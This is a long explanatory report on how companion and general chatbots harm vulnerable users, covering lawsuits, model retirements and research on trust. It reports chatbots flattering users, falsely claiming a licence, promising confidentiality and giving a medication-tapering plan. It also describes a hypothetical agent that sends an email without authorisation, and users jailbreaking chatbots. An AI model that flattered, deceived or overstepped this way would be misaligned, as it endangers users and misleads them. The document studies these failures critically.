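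All five flattered the user at times, and two eventually gave the user a plan for coming off the medicine. The table covers one of those two, a "therapist".

| Approximate message | How the character responded |
|---|---|
| 48 | Asked about side effects and whether the user had spoken to a doctor |
| 64 | Praised the user's bravery in deciding to stop the medicine |
| 68 | Warned of withdrawal and advised stopping only with a doctor's guidance |
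| 97 | Gave the user a plan for reducing the dose |
| 108 | Told the user that this was the right decision |
| 115 | "Forget the professional advice for a moment" |

The safeguard weakened unevenly. Four messages after praising the decision, the character was cautious again, and a user who checked then would have found its advice quite responsible. The "psychiatrist" resisted for longer and did not support coming off the medicine until about message 149. Both characters would have passed a test of 10 or 20 messages.

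The characters invited every kind of trust. One claimed ability by falsely saying it was licensed. One told the user "I care about you", and all five promised confidentiality that the company's policies did not provide. Some also claimed to have suffered in the same way, saying "I've been there too" or "I've lived pieces of this too". A human therapist might say this sincerely, but the characters' claims were false and made their advice seem to come from experience.

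Other lines discredited anyone who might disagree. One character told the user, "You know your own mind better than anyone with a clipboard ever could". Another said, "I'm supposed to tell you to trust the professionals", which sounds like a friend confiding in the user and makes the standard safety advice seem like a formality.

Character.AI's rules prohibited characters that give medical advice. Conversations with a therapist character opened with a notice that it was not a real person or a licensed professional, but the notice disappeared once the user started writing. A general warning to treat everything as fiction stayed at the bottom of the screen. Afterwards, the platform sent emails that read "Therapy bot sent you a message", which drew the user back to the character that had given the bad advice.

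One tester's five conversations can show that these failures happen, but not how often. The two groups campaign for stricter rules, and they chose a scenario likely to expose a weakness. The tester was not ill and had no medicine to stop taking, so the results do not show whether a patient would have believed the characters.

### How a false belief can grow over many turns

A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with the beliefs of someone who is losing touch with reality. Dohnány and colleagues call this process bidirectional belief amplification and compare it to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. For example, a man might tell a chatbot that he suspects his colleagues are plotting against him. If the chatbot agrees, he may become more certain, and his next messages may then lead the chatbot to agree more strongly.

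1. He describes a conversation that stopped when he entered the room and asks what it means.
2. The chatbot, which is prone to sycophancy, treats his suspicion as reasonable.
3. He takes the reply as an outside opinion from someone knowledgeable, and becomes more certain.
4. He writes with more conviction and mentions new "evidence", all of which becomes part of the conversation.
5. The chatbot bases its next reply on that conversation, and so accepts the plot more readily than before.

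The error is in the third step. The chatbot's only information about the man's colleagues comes from him, so he doesn't have the second opinion he thinks he has. As he comes to rely on it, he may also talk less to people who could tell him that the colleagues were planning a birthday lunch.

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user whose level of paranoia varied between conversations. Another copy played a chatbot that responded in one of six ways, ranging from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. Paranoia in the simulated user increased paranoia in the chatbot, and vice versa.

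These simulations are decent evidence that a chatbot adapts to a paranoid user in an unhelpful way. They are much weaker evidence about people, because no people took part, and a model playing a suspicious employee may give way more or less easily than a real one. The researchers also instructed some of the simulated chatbots to feed the paranoia, to imitate what a long conversation might produce.

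Lawsuits describe similar loops in real conversations. Hannah Madden, who was 32, first used ChatGPT for work and later asked it about philosophy and spirituality. She alleges that it encouraged delusions, including the idea that she was not human, and affirmed suicidal thoughts she expressed during a crisis. She later entered psychiatric care involuntarily. OpenAI has admitted, without referring to her case, that its GPT-4o model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

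Ordinary events can expose some false beliefs. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026), a report on ChatGPT users' delusions, begins with Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer who went to a beach for a date with another writer, named Aven, who never came. Waiting at the agreed time and place can clearly disprove a belief that someone will be there, but a belief in secret surveillance can't be tested this way, because finding no cameras may only suggest that somebody hid them well.

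### What psychiatrists have shown about delusions

Dohnány and colleagues' article in *Nature Mental Health* is an overview that makes an argument, not a study of patients. Two of its authors have seen similar dynamics in people with emerging psychosis and mania at UK clinics, and the article also cites media reports of delusions, suicide and violence. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to infer causes from such reports. Their only evidence that chatbots drive delusions in real people comes from these cases.

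The main difficulty is that people who are already unwell may seek out chatbots. People with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated and lonely, which makes them more likely to have long conversations with a chatbot. Someone with social anxiety may prefer a conversation partner that can't reject them. And people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, so the same illness could explain both the delusion and the importance they give a chatbot's remarks.

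When someone talks to a chatbot for weeks and then becomes psychotic, there are at least three possible explanations. The chatbot may have triggered an illness that would not otherwise have begun. It may have worsened or prolonged an illness that had already started. Or the person may have become ill anyway and talked about it to the chatbot, much as patients in earlier decades had delusions about the radio. Even worsening or prolonging an existing illness would be a serious safety failure. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff who already had bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it.

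Large totals also do not show whether chatbots harm users' mental health. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 out of 800 million people. Any product with that many users will have many who are psychotic or suicidal, even if it makes nobody worse. To tell whether chatbot use caused the symptoms, researchers would need to know when the symptoms and heavy use each began, and how similar people fared without a chatbot.

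### What the courts have and have not decided

Most of what the public knows about these conversations comes from lawsuits, in which the plaintiffs choose what to quote. The table lists the main cases and their status.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, over Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Sexualised chats, growing isolation and no help when he expressed suicidal thoughts | Settled in principle in January 2026 |
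| *Raine v. OpenAI*, over Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT supported his suicidal plans and discouraged him from confiding in others | Part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco |
| Two suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself | ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him | His estate's federal suit is going ahead, separately from her estate's state suit |
| *Habib v. OpenAI*, over Mathias Habib, 15 | Philosophical conversations convinced him that life was suffering | Filed in October 2026 |
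| Eight state attorneys general against OpenAI | False claims of safety, and design that builds dependency | Filed in October 2026 in separate state courts |

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker and Google, which had licensed some of the company's technology, in October 2024. The two companies agreed to settle her case and several similar ones, Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The filings contained no admission of liability, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The settlement does not establish whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

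OpenAI denies that its product was responsible for Raine's death. Its admissions about long conversations, filters and GPT-4o are general, and it does not concede in any of them that a particular reply caused a particular death. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company asked people to reserve judgment because the first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The request is fair, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in it and holds many of the records that could supply the missing details.

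In early 2026, a San Francisco judge brought together the first California cases against OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. Lawyers described eight cases in their request to combine them, and five of those concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

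The number of suits had grown to about two dozen by July, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected it to reach 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, the judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). These steps organise the litigation but do not establish what ChatGPT caused, and the cases could take years.

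In April, a judge issued a temporary emergency order requiring OpenAI to keep a man's account locked after his former girlfriend alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was not a finding that the chatbot had caused the delusions.

The October suits include a response to the objection about earlier illness. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several plaintiffs, describes Habib as a healthy boy with no history of mental health problems and adds that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is right, it rules out one alternative explanation, but it doesn't show that the conversations caused his death, since families and police can't always discover why someone died. The group also says that two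 surviving plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, experienced "AI-induced psychosis", but using that term assumes the causal link they would have to prove.

According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the state attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe and trustworthy when they were harmful, and their case does not rest on any single death. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company worked to build dependency. These cases are therefore partly about whether OpenAI encouraged users to trust ChatGPT more than they should have.

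### Whether users leave, excuse it or rely more

Almost all the evidence on what people do after a harmful exchange comes from individual accounts. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) used language models to sort 2,428 Reddit posts by theme. The posts came from two communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. One isolated user described being addicted for about a year before receiving a reply so "gross and triggering" that it brought on intense guilt and shame. The user saw this as a possible turning point and wanted to stop.

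A harmful reply may have been a reason for this person to leave. But the post only shows that they intended to, and stopping can be difficult. Zhu and colleagues classified 56 posts as mainly about harmful replies and damage to mental health, and 153 as mainly about relapse, recovery and support. People who join a forum on chatbot addiction have usually decided that they have a problem. Someone who excused a harmful reply, or found it comforting, would have little reason to post there.

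Lawsuits have a similar bias, because plaintiffs have turned against the company. But their accounts of the time before that often describe continued trust. Raine's family and Madden both describe people who kept returning to ChatGPT as its replies got worse. If these accounts are accurate, the users may not have seen anything to excuse, and the harmful replies could even have increased their trust, because a reply that agrees with a person's despair or suspicion can make them feel understood.

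Companies could learn more from their own records. OpenAI already uses software and clinicians to judge whether replies in sensitive conversations were safe. It could compare how soon users returned, how long they wrote and how often they mentioned other people after an unsafe reply with the same measures for users in similar distress who received a safe one. The study would need strict privacy protection, and researchers could not tell whether someone who never returned had lost trust, found help or died.

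## Why can safety fixes and product changes hurt attached users?

When a company changes a chatbot to make it safer, people who are attached to it may feel the change as a loss. A woman who has confided in a companion for a year may open the app and find that it refuses to discuss a subject they used to talk about, or that it now replies coldly. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety or regulatory pressure caused 15 of them, commercial or organisational trouble caused 11, and ordinary product development caused five (one had two causes).

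Five of the 30 left the chatbot available but restricted what users could say to it or ask of it. The company did not give adequate notice in any of those five. A sudden refusal can hurt because it comes in the companion's voice. The company may only have adjusted a filter, but the user sees her partner reject a subject it welcomed the day before. If she has just confided something shameful, she may take the refusal as a judgement on her. Zhu and colleagues cite research suggesting that abrupt refusals can cause distress, but they did not measure this. Most of the direct evidence concerns larger changes.

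### When a chatbot no longer seems like the same one

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, attribute these reactions to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the original companion has gone even though the app still works. They draw on research showing that someone seems more like a different person to others after a change in morality or personality than after a change in memories or desires.

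In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) proposes that users judge whether an AI is still the same one by how they recognise it, how it usually behaves, and what it is to them in particular. Some details would count much more than others, so losing a private joke might matter more than a new voice. The theory is mainly about future robots and has not been tested.

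De Freitas and colleagues tested their explanation in two experiments with 320 and 302 users of companion apps. Participants imagined that their app had just received an update and rated how much they would mourn the original companion.

| Experiment | Imagined update | Average mourning (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First | No change | 8.5 |
| First | No change, with the option to go back | 16.2 |
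| First | The companion turns cold and rejects the user | 50.6 |
| First | The companion turns cold, with the option to go back | 39.0 |
| Second | No change | 13.9 |
| Second | The companion understands language better | 21.4 |
| Second | The companion can talk to, and love, many more users at once | 40.0 |

The option to go back reduced mourning for a companion that had turned cold, but mourning was still far higher than if nothing had changed. In the second experiment, both updates increased mourning even though participants agreed that they made the companion more capable. A developer could therefore upset users with a change that looks like a clear improvement. People who imagine an update for a minute may misjudge how they would feel about a real one, so evidence from actual changes matters more.

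### Replika removes erotic roleplay

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. It gave the company 20 days to meet its requirements. Replika strengthened its age checks but also removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had joined in before now replied, "let's change the subject".

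Do and colleagues report that Replika did not announce the change beforehand. According to De Freitas and colleagues, users were unsure why it had happened or how long it would last, and some described it as sexual rejection. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, the company let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

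Many of these users were strongly attached to their chatbots. In a separate survey, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing Replika and various other things. Expected mourning averaged 64 out of 100 for Replika, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The researchers had recruited them through Replika's official online communities, so they were probably more devoted than most users.

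To see how users reacted to the removal itself, the researchers analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. The number of posts rose from 93 a day to 374, so counting negative posts would exaggerate the change in mood. But the share of negative posts also rose, from about 25% to 38%, while the share of positive posts fell from about 26% to 16%. The researchers found no similar shift in the same period of 2022 or around a later Replika update.

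Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from four (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%), and posts mentioning refunds rose from three to 321. The researchers also read 100 posts their software had labelled as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 linked it to losing that Replika altogether.

The comparisons with other periods make it likely that the removal caused the darker mood in these communities. They can't show how the typical user felt, because people who were upset had the most reason to post. Mentioning depression in a post also doesn't establish that the user was clinically depressed.

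### Soulmate closes

Replika's users could still talk to their companions, but Soulmate's users lost theirs completely when the app closed later in 2023, after organisational changes. Do and colleagues found that the company gave users about a week's notice but no help with the transition, such as a way to keep their conversations.

Jaime Banks surveyed 58 users around the time of the closure, using open-ended questions. They spent an average of 16.8 hours a week on the app, and one spent 84, according to a table in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026). Some users called the closure a deletion, and others called it a death or a murder by the developers.

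In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) summarizes Banks's work and explains that how people coped depended partly on what they thought the companion was. Those who thought of it as a persona that could move tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only within Soulmate grieved it as a permanent loss.

Banks's survey of 58 volunteers shows the range of reactions among heavy users, but not how common each reaction was. It had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have had other causes.

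### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, restores it and retires it

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) reconstructs GPT-4o's history largely from OpenAI's records. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users, then restored it within days |
| September 2025 | Announced and confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive conversations to another model, whichever one the user had chosen |
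| 29 January 2026 | Announced that it would retire GPT-4o |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

The August removal of GPT-4o was only partly a safety fix. Do and colleagues classify it as product development, and OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model. But OpenAI also said that GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o included reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance." The company said it brought GPT-4o back because some users needed more time to move their work and preferred the older model's conversational style.

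Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, made by 381 accounts on X in the nine days around the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, with some overlap. One user, who had named the chatbot Hugh, wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". Another said of a companion called Rui that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui", although ChatGPT was still available. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who wrote, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning."

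Many users were also angry at having no say. Of the posts with complaints about losing a choice, 28% included arguments about rights, compared with 15% of other posts, but they were not reliably more likely to express grief or betrayal. This suggests that losing the model and having no say were separate grievances. Letting users choose the old model would resolve both for as long as it stayed available, but advance notice of a final retirement would ease the complaint about fairness more than the grief.

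Wu's study covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. Among those that made a demand, 46% called for the company to explain itself or take responsibility, compared with 42% that called for access to the model.

Posting peaked around the final retirement, even though OpenAI had given two weeks' notice this time. The notice gave people time to organise, so the peak doesn't show that the notice made their distress worse.

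Both studies selected people who used a protest hashtag, so their findings don't cover users who switched to GPT-5 without minding. Wu also used a language model to sort the posts. So far, one person has checked only the coding of reasons, recoding 200 posts and agreeing moderately well with the models.

### What the research across many cases shows

Alcívar Ponce and colleagues searched four databases for studies of emotional dependency and grief after people lost a companion AI or saw it altered. They selected 14 studies from 977 separate records. Seven were qualitative, two analysed large collections of online text, two were surveys taken at one point in time, and three used a combination of methods. Replika was the companion AI studied most often.

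Users in these studies described crying, confusion, poor sleep and the feeling of talking to a stranger. Some tried to restore the old personality by rewording their prompts or by jailbreaking the chatbot (tricking it into ignoring its restrictions). Others deleted the app, moved to another one or spent more time with people. The review also describes "disenfranchised grief", meaning grief that other people do not recognise as legitimate. For example, someone mourning a chatbot may expect ridicule from colleagues instead of the sympathy they could expect after a spouse's death.

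The review rates 13 of the 14 studies as high quality, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. The rating tool measures how well researchers carried out their chosen design, and even well-run interviews can't show that an update caused depression. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence does not support causal conclusions and that the symptoms were mostly self-reported rather than clinically diagnosed.

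Several of the 14 studies also have little to do with actual loss. The review classifies three as studies of ordinary use or feared loss. It counts a four-country survey as a study of actual disruption, but the survey's main result on grief is that 35% of respondents missed their chatbot after several days. The search left out paywalled work, and the review does not include the before-and-after study of Replika.

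In the broadest comparison of real events, Do and colleagues collected 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from communities affected by 19 disruptions, covering the 90 days before each one and the 14 days after. They used software to estimate what share of each day's posts expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal feelings, and to analyze how the wording expressed grief.

In their model, leaving out some adjustments, the expected level of a measure on day t before the change is α + βt, where α is the starting level and β the trend. From the day of the change, the model adds θ + ψt, where θ is the immediate jump and ψ the change in trend. Comparisons with communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa helped account for wider shifts in mood. On average, anxiety, stress and suicidal expression jumped immediately, and the language of grief became more intense.

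The jump partly results from how the researchers chose the events. They included a change only if users lost the companion completely or there was a documented negative reaction to it. The software also works from words and short phrases, so it could mistake "they killed her", written about a companion, for a sign of suicidal feeling.

Across the events, users' reactions were worse on several measures when a change took away something that sustained their relationship with the chatbot, and when the company gave them no practical help with the transition.

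### Why people stay after a change they hate

When a companion chatbot turns cold, many users have nowhere better to go. Vecchione and colleagues call general-purpose assistants a form of care infrastructure because they fill gaps left by other support. One of their participants could not pay $200 for therapy and found even an online service's reduced rate too expensive. Another had struggled to find a therapist after moving to the United States. A subscription of about $20 a month may be the only regular support people in this position can afford.

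Vecchione and colleagues argue that continued use is not evidence of trust. Someone can resent an update, distrust the company and still keep using the app. When a chatbot refuses a request and tells such a person to see a therapist, it also takes away one kind of help without providing another.

Moving to a different chatbot may not restore what someone has lost. One participant, who had spent months building a romantic persona on ChatGPT, said OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o had "lobotomized" the persona. When he tried to recreate her on another platform, he got "a xerox of a Xerox". He could move some of the material that had shaped her, but the new model answered differently.

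### Whether to change a chatbot gradually or at once

A company that discovers a harmful design can hurt users by changing it, but leaving it in place keeps them at risk. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 relieved many people, but it also kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. The company has admitted that the model sometimes missed signs of delusion.

If a company removes a design feature to protect attached users, it may distress them and make them suspicious of the next safeguard. Wu found that 21% of the #keep4o posts that made demands opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, a category that includes safety mechanisms and the rerouting of sensitive conversations. A user who has lost a companion to one update may see a new filter as another attempt to take it away. If she then jailbreaks the chatbot, she could end up with less protection than before. Researchers have not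 measured trust in safeguards before and after such a change, so this worry is reasonable but unproven.

The case for changing a chatbot gradually is that sudden changes seem to add to users' sense of loss. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, people who were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than those whose interaction stopped suddenly, especially if they were more attached. A warning gives people time to say goodbye, save what matters to them and arrange other support.

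Practical help also seems to matter, but companies offered it in only eight of the 30 disruptions. Inflection let users of its Pi chatbot export their conversations when the company shifted its focus to business customers. As Embodied was closing, it released a way to keep the basic functions of Moxie, its companion robot for children, running.

These measures have limits. An exported history can preserve memories without preserving the chatbot's personality, and it becomes another private record that could leak. It could also carry the harm over to a new chatbot, for example if a man uploads a year of conversations in which the old one agreed that his neighbours were spying on him.

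The case for acting at once is strongest when the chatbot's behaviour could kill someone. If it helps suicidal users plan their deaths, giving two weeks' notice of a fix leaves them in danger for two more weeks, and attached users may be the most likely to follow its advice. Waiting can also make the fix more painful, because more people form a bond with the flawed version. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days, before many people could have become attached to it.

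Users' protests are also a poor guide to whether a design is good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. This is a fair reason to read petitions with caution, but it does not justify a company dismissing every complaint, because people who valued GPT-4o's help with their work or their loneliness had their own reasons to object.

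A company can avoid much of the conflict if it can separate the dangerous behaviour from the rest of the chatbot. It can block instructions for self-harm the same day, explain why, and leave the companion's name, memory and manner unchanged. If a model is only out of date, the company can retire it slowly, with notice and a period of continued access.

Safety fixes are hardest when users love the trait that causes the harm, such as a chatbot's constant agreement or its romance with a teenager. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would phase out open-ended chat for under-18s by late November, limiting them to two hours a day in the meantime. Some users still found the loss highly distressing, according to later research that Do and colleagues cite.

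## Do people stop trusting or using a chatbot after it fails?

People generally trust a chatbot less after a failure they notice, but many keep using it. How far trust falls depends on whether the failure makes them doubt the chatbot's ability or its integrity, and on how much good experience they've had with it. Whether they keep using it also depends on practical matters, such as whether they have a better alternative. Nobody seems to have tracked ordinary users before and after each kind of failure, so the evidence comes from short experiments, forum posts, opinion polls and research on people and robots.

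### Failures that users never notice

A failure cannot lower a user's trust if she never notices it. If a chatbot gives her a wrong but harmless answer about a medicine and she never checks it, she will remember a helpful conversation and may trust the chatbot slightly more. A data leak also cannot lower her trust until she hears about it.

A failure can even raise trust, as Cheng and colleagues found with flattery. If a user later realizes that the chatbot was flattering her, she may have to reconsider months of conversations at once, which could hurt her trust much more than a single error would.

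### Doubts about ability and doubts about integrity

Research on trust between people distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared apologies with denials after each kind. Later work on organisations, summarised by Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi, found that integrity failures damage trust more than competence failures do, and that apologies repair less of the damage.

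A likely reason is that one mistake reveals less about someone's skill than one dishonest act reveals about their honesty. Even a good accountant makes a mistake occasionally, and careful work afterwards can make up for it. But if she steals from a client, years of correct tax returns do little to show that she is honest, because accountants who steal also file most returns correctly.

*Is Trust for Sale?* reports two experiments in which financial compensation helped restore trust after a competence failure but not after an integrity failure. Paying people more than they had lost worked no better than repaying the exact amount. By analogy, a refund might satisfy a companion app's users after an outage, but probably not after they learn that the company misled them about privacy.

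*Denial and Empathy* summarises research finding that denial can restore trust better than an apology when someone's integrity is in question, while refusing to confirm or deny the accusation works poorly. This is presumably because apologising for dishonesty confirms it. The finding is a poor guide for companies, because a false denial could restore trust they don't deserve.

A chatbot's failures are harder to classify. When a "therapist" character falsely promises confidentiality, one user may see a failure of ability, where a language model produced a plausible but wrong sentence. Another may see a lie, and a third may blame the company for allowing it. The kind of trust that falls, and whether it is trust in the chatbot or in its maker, depends on the explanation the user accepts.

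In experiments described in the University of Basel's *Conversing with chatbots*, participants read conversations with a fictional chatbot called Conversea, and their trust depended most on its competence and integrity. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* notes that a competence failure can also make people question a chatbot's integrity, even in unrelated matters.

The distinction will matter more as chatbots start acting for their users. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that an AI agent can do good work while exceeding what the user authorised. For example, it might write an excellent email to the user's estranged brother and send it without asking.

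### Why one mistake matters less in a long relationship

A simple calculation shows how experience can protect trust. The example is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from a study.

Suppose a user judges a chatbot only by how often its replies turn out well. A Beta distribution can represent her beliefs about that success rate. She starts with Beta(1,1), which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s good replies and f failures, her beliefs become Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), and the success rate she expects is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f).

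| Good exchanges so far | Expected success rate | After one failure | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5/6, or 0.83 | 5/7, or 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 201/202, or 0.995 | 201/203, or 0.990 | 0.005 |

The same failure lowers the new user's expectation about 24 times as much as the long-term user's. It would take 40 failures in a row for the long-term user to expect less of the chatbot than the new user did before any failure. So someone who keeps trusting a chatbot after a mistake may be responding sensibly to a long record.

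But that record may be worse than she thinks. If she counted 30 flattering replies as good advice, they raised her estimate when they should have lowered it. And if the company has replaced the model, much of her experience was with a different system. Her expected failure rate has also doubled, from about 0.5% to 1%, which hardly matters for film recommendations but could matter a lot for medication. The formula also gives all her experience equal weight, whereas research cited in *Assistant or Actor?* suggests that people change their expectations cautiously, so early experiences have a lasting influence.

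The calculation doesn't work when a failure reveals bad intent, because the earlier good exchanges may not be evidence of good intent. Suppose a user is 95% sure (odds of 19 to 1) that her companion app is designed with her interests in mind. After 200 pleasant exchanges, she discovers instructions for the companion to make users feel guilty about cancelling. A self-serving app would have been just as pleasant, so those exchanges don't help her decide which kind she has. If she thinks such instructions are 50 times as likely in a self-serving app, the odds become 19 to 50, and her confidence falls to about 28%, the same as if she had made the discovery after four exchanges.

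### What users complain about

People complain most about ordinary mistakes. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The posts dated from November 2022 to June 2025. A language model extracted about 32,300 reports of problems and sorted them into the seven categories of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The model's choice of category matched the researchers' in 87% of a sample of 200.

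| Category | Share of reports | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 58.4% | Invented sources, inconsistent answers, misunderstood requests |
| Transparency and accountability | 16.4% | Confusing design, unanswered complaints |
| Security and resilience | 9.3% | Service disruption, users getting around restrictions |
| Safety | 6.4% | Dangerous advice, emotional overreliance |
| Fairness | 4.5% | Stereotypes about gender, race or illness |
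| Privacy | 3.9% | Use of conversations for training, trouble deleting data |
| Explainability | 1.2% | No clear account of how the chatbot reached an answer |

These shares reflect what people write about, and people notice an invented source much more easily than a privacy problem. In Pew Research Center polling reported by The Next Web (2026), 71% of Americans agreed that AI will make personal data less secure, so many people seem to worry about privacy without a particular incident to report. The security category also doesn't measure leaks well, because it includes outages and users' attempts to bypass a chatbot's restrictions.

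Some safety complaints came from people who had noticed sycophancy. One user said that ChatGPT helped people justify bad behaviour and encouraged them to see everyone else as the problem. Another, who has ADHD, said that when they believed they couldn't do something, chatbots never questioned the belief and only looked for ways around the problem. ChatGPT accounted for a larger share of safety complaints than of complaints overall. That doesn't establish that ChatGPT was less safe, because its users may have asked it for different kinds of help.

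Many users responded to unreliable answers by checking facts or comparing several chatbots. Li and colleagues call this a pragmatic trade-off, in which people accept an unreliable tool because it is still useful. Others felt they had little choice. One Gemini user complained that refusing to let Google train on their conversations meant losing their chat history, and that this made the product almost unusable.

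The study can't show how many people quit, because someone who has given up on a chatbot has less reason to discuss it. It also focused on general-purpose chatbots, and many of its posts came from AI communities, so it may miss much of what people experience on companion apps.

### Can an apology or correction restore trust?

The best way for a chatbot to apologise seems to depend on the mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, caught a chatbot making an error. In one, the chatbot got a reservation time wrong; in another, it cited an article that did not exist; and in the third, it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who then asked whether it would have said the same to a boy.

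Participants repeatedly chose between two apologies drawn from three types. The rote apology was only "I'm sorry", the explanatory one gave a cause for the error, and the empathic one acknowledged how the error could affect Alice. All three then corrected the mistake.

People preferred the explanatory apology for the wrong reservation time and the empathic one for the biased career advice. For the invented article, they had no clear preference after correction for multiple comparisons. In the career example, the explanation attributed the bias to stereotypes in the chatbot's training data, and some participants took this as an excuse.

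Participants also rated whether each error would make them angry or make them refuse to use the chatbot again. These ratings, combined into one measure, averaged below the middle of the scale and did not differ reliably between errors. But participants were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented article or the biased advice than after the wrong time. An error can therefore reduce trust without making people much more inclined to stop using the chatbot.

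The experiment measured which apology people preferred, not whether an apology restored trust. Alice was always satisfied with the correction, and the researchers chose errors that a user could plausibly detect, which excluded flattery.

Sen and Lee (2026) looked more directly at trust in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*. They recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew itself, a web page or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim.

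All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by similar amounts. But people rated the correction 5.59 out of 7 for trustworthiness when it came from Drew, compared with 4.79 from Dr. Kerry and 4.76 from the web page. Among those Drew corrected, people who had disclosed more to it tended to change their belief more. This link did not appear with the other two corrections.

Some participants began to distrust the friendliness. One who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry doubted Drew's integrity because of a factual error, and felt that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

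Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserves a chatbot's credibility, but their experiment didn't include a group that saw no error or measure trust before the error. They therefore can't tell whether the chatbot, Drew, kept all its trust or only lost less. The benefit may also depend on users misunderstanding the correction. One participant said Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. A company could gain trust in the same way by making a chatbot admit mistakes gracefully, without making it more accurate.

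### Repeated failures and broken promises

Most of the evidence on repeated failures comes from studies of robots. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot that failed three times. Each time, it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure, with no reliable further change after the second and third. Trust did not clearly differ between people who saw the same failure three times and those who saw three different ones.

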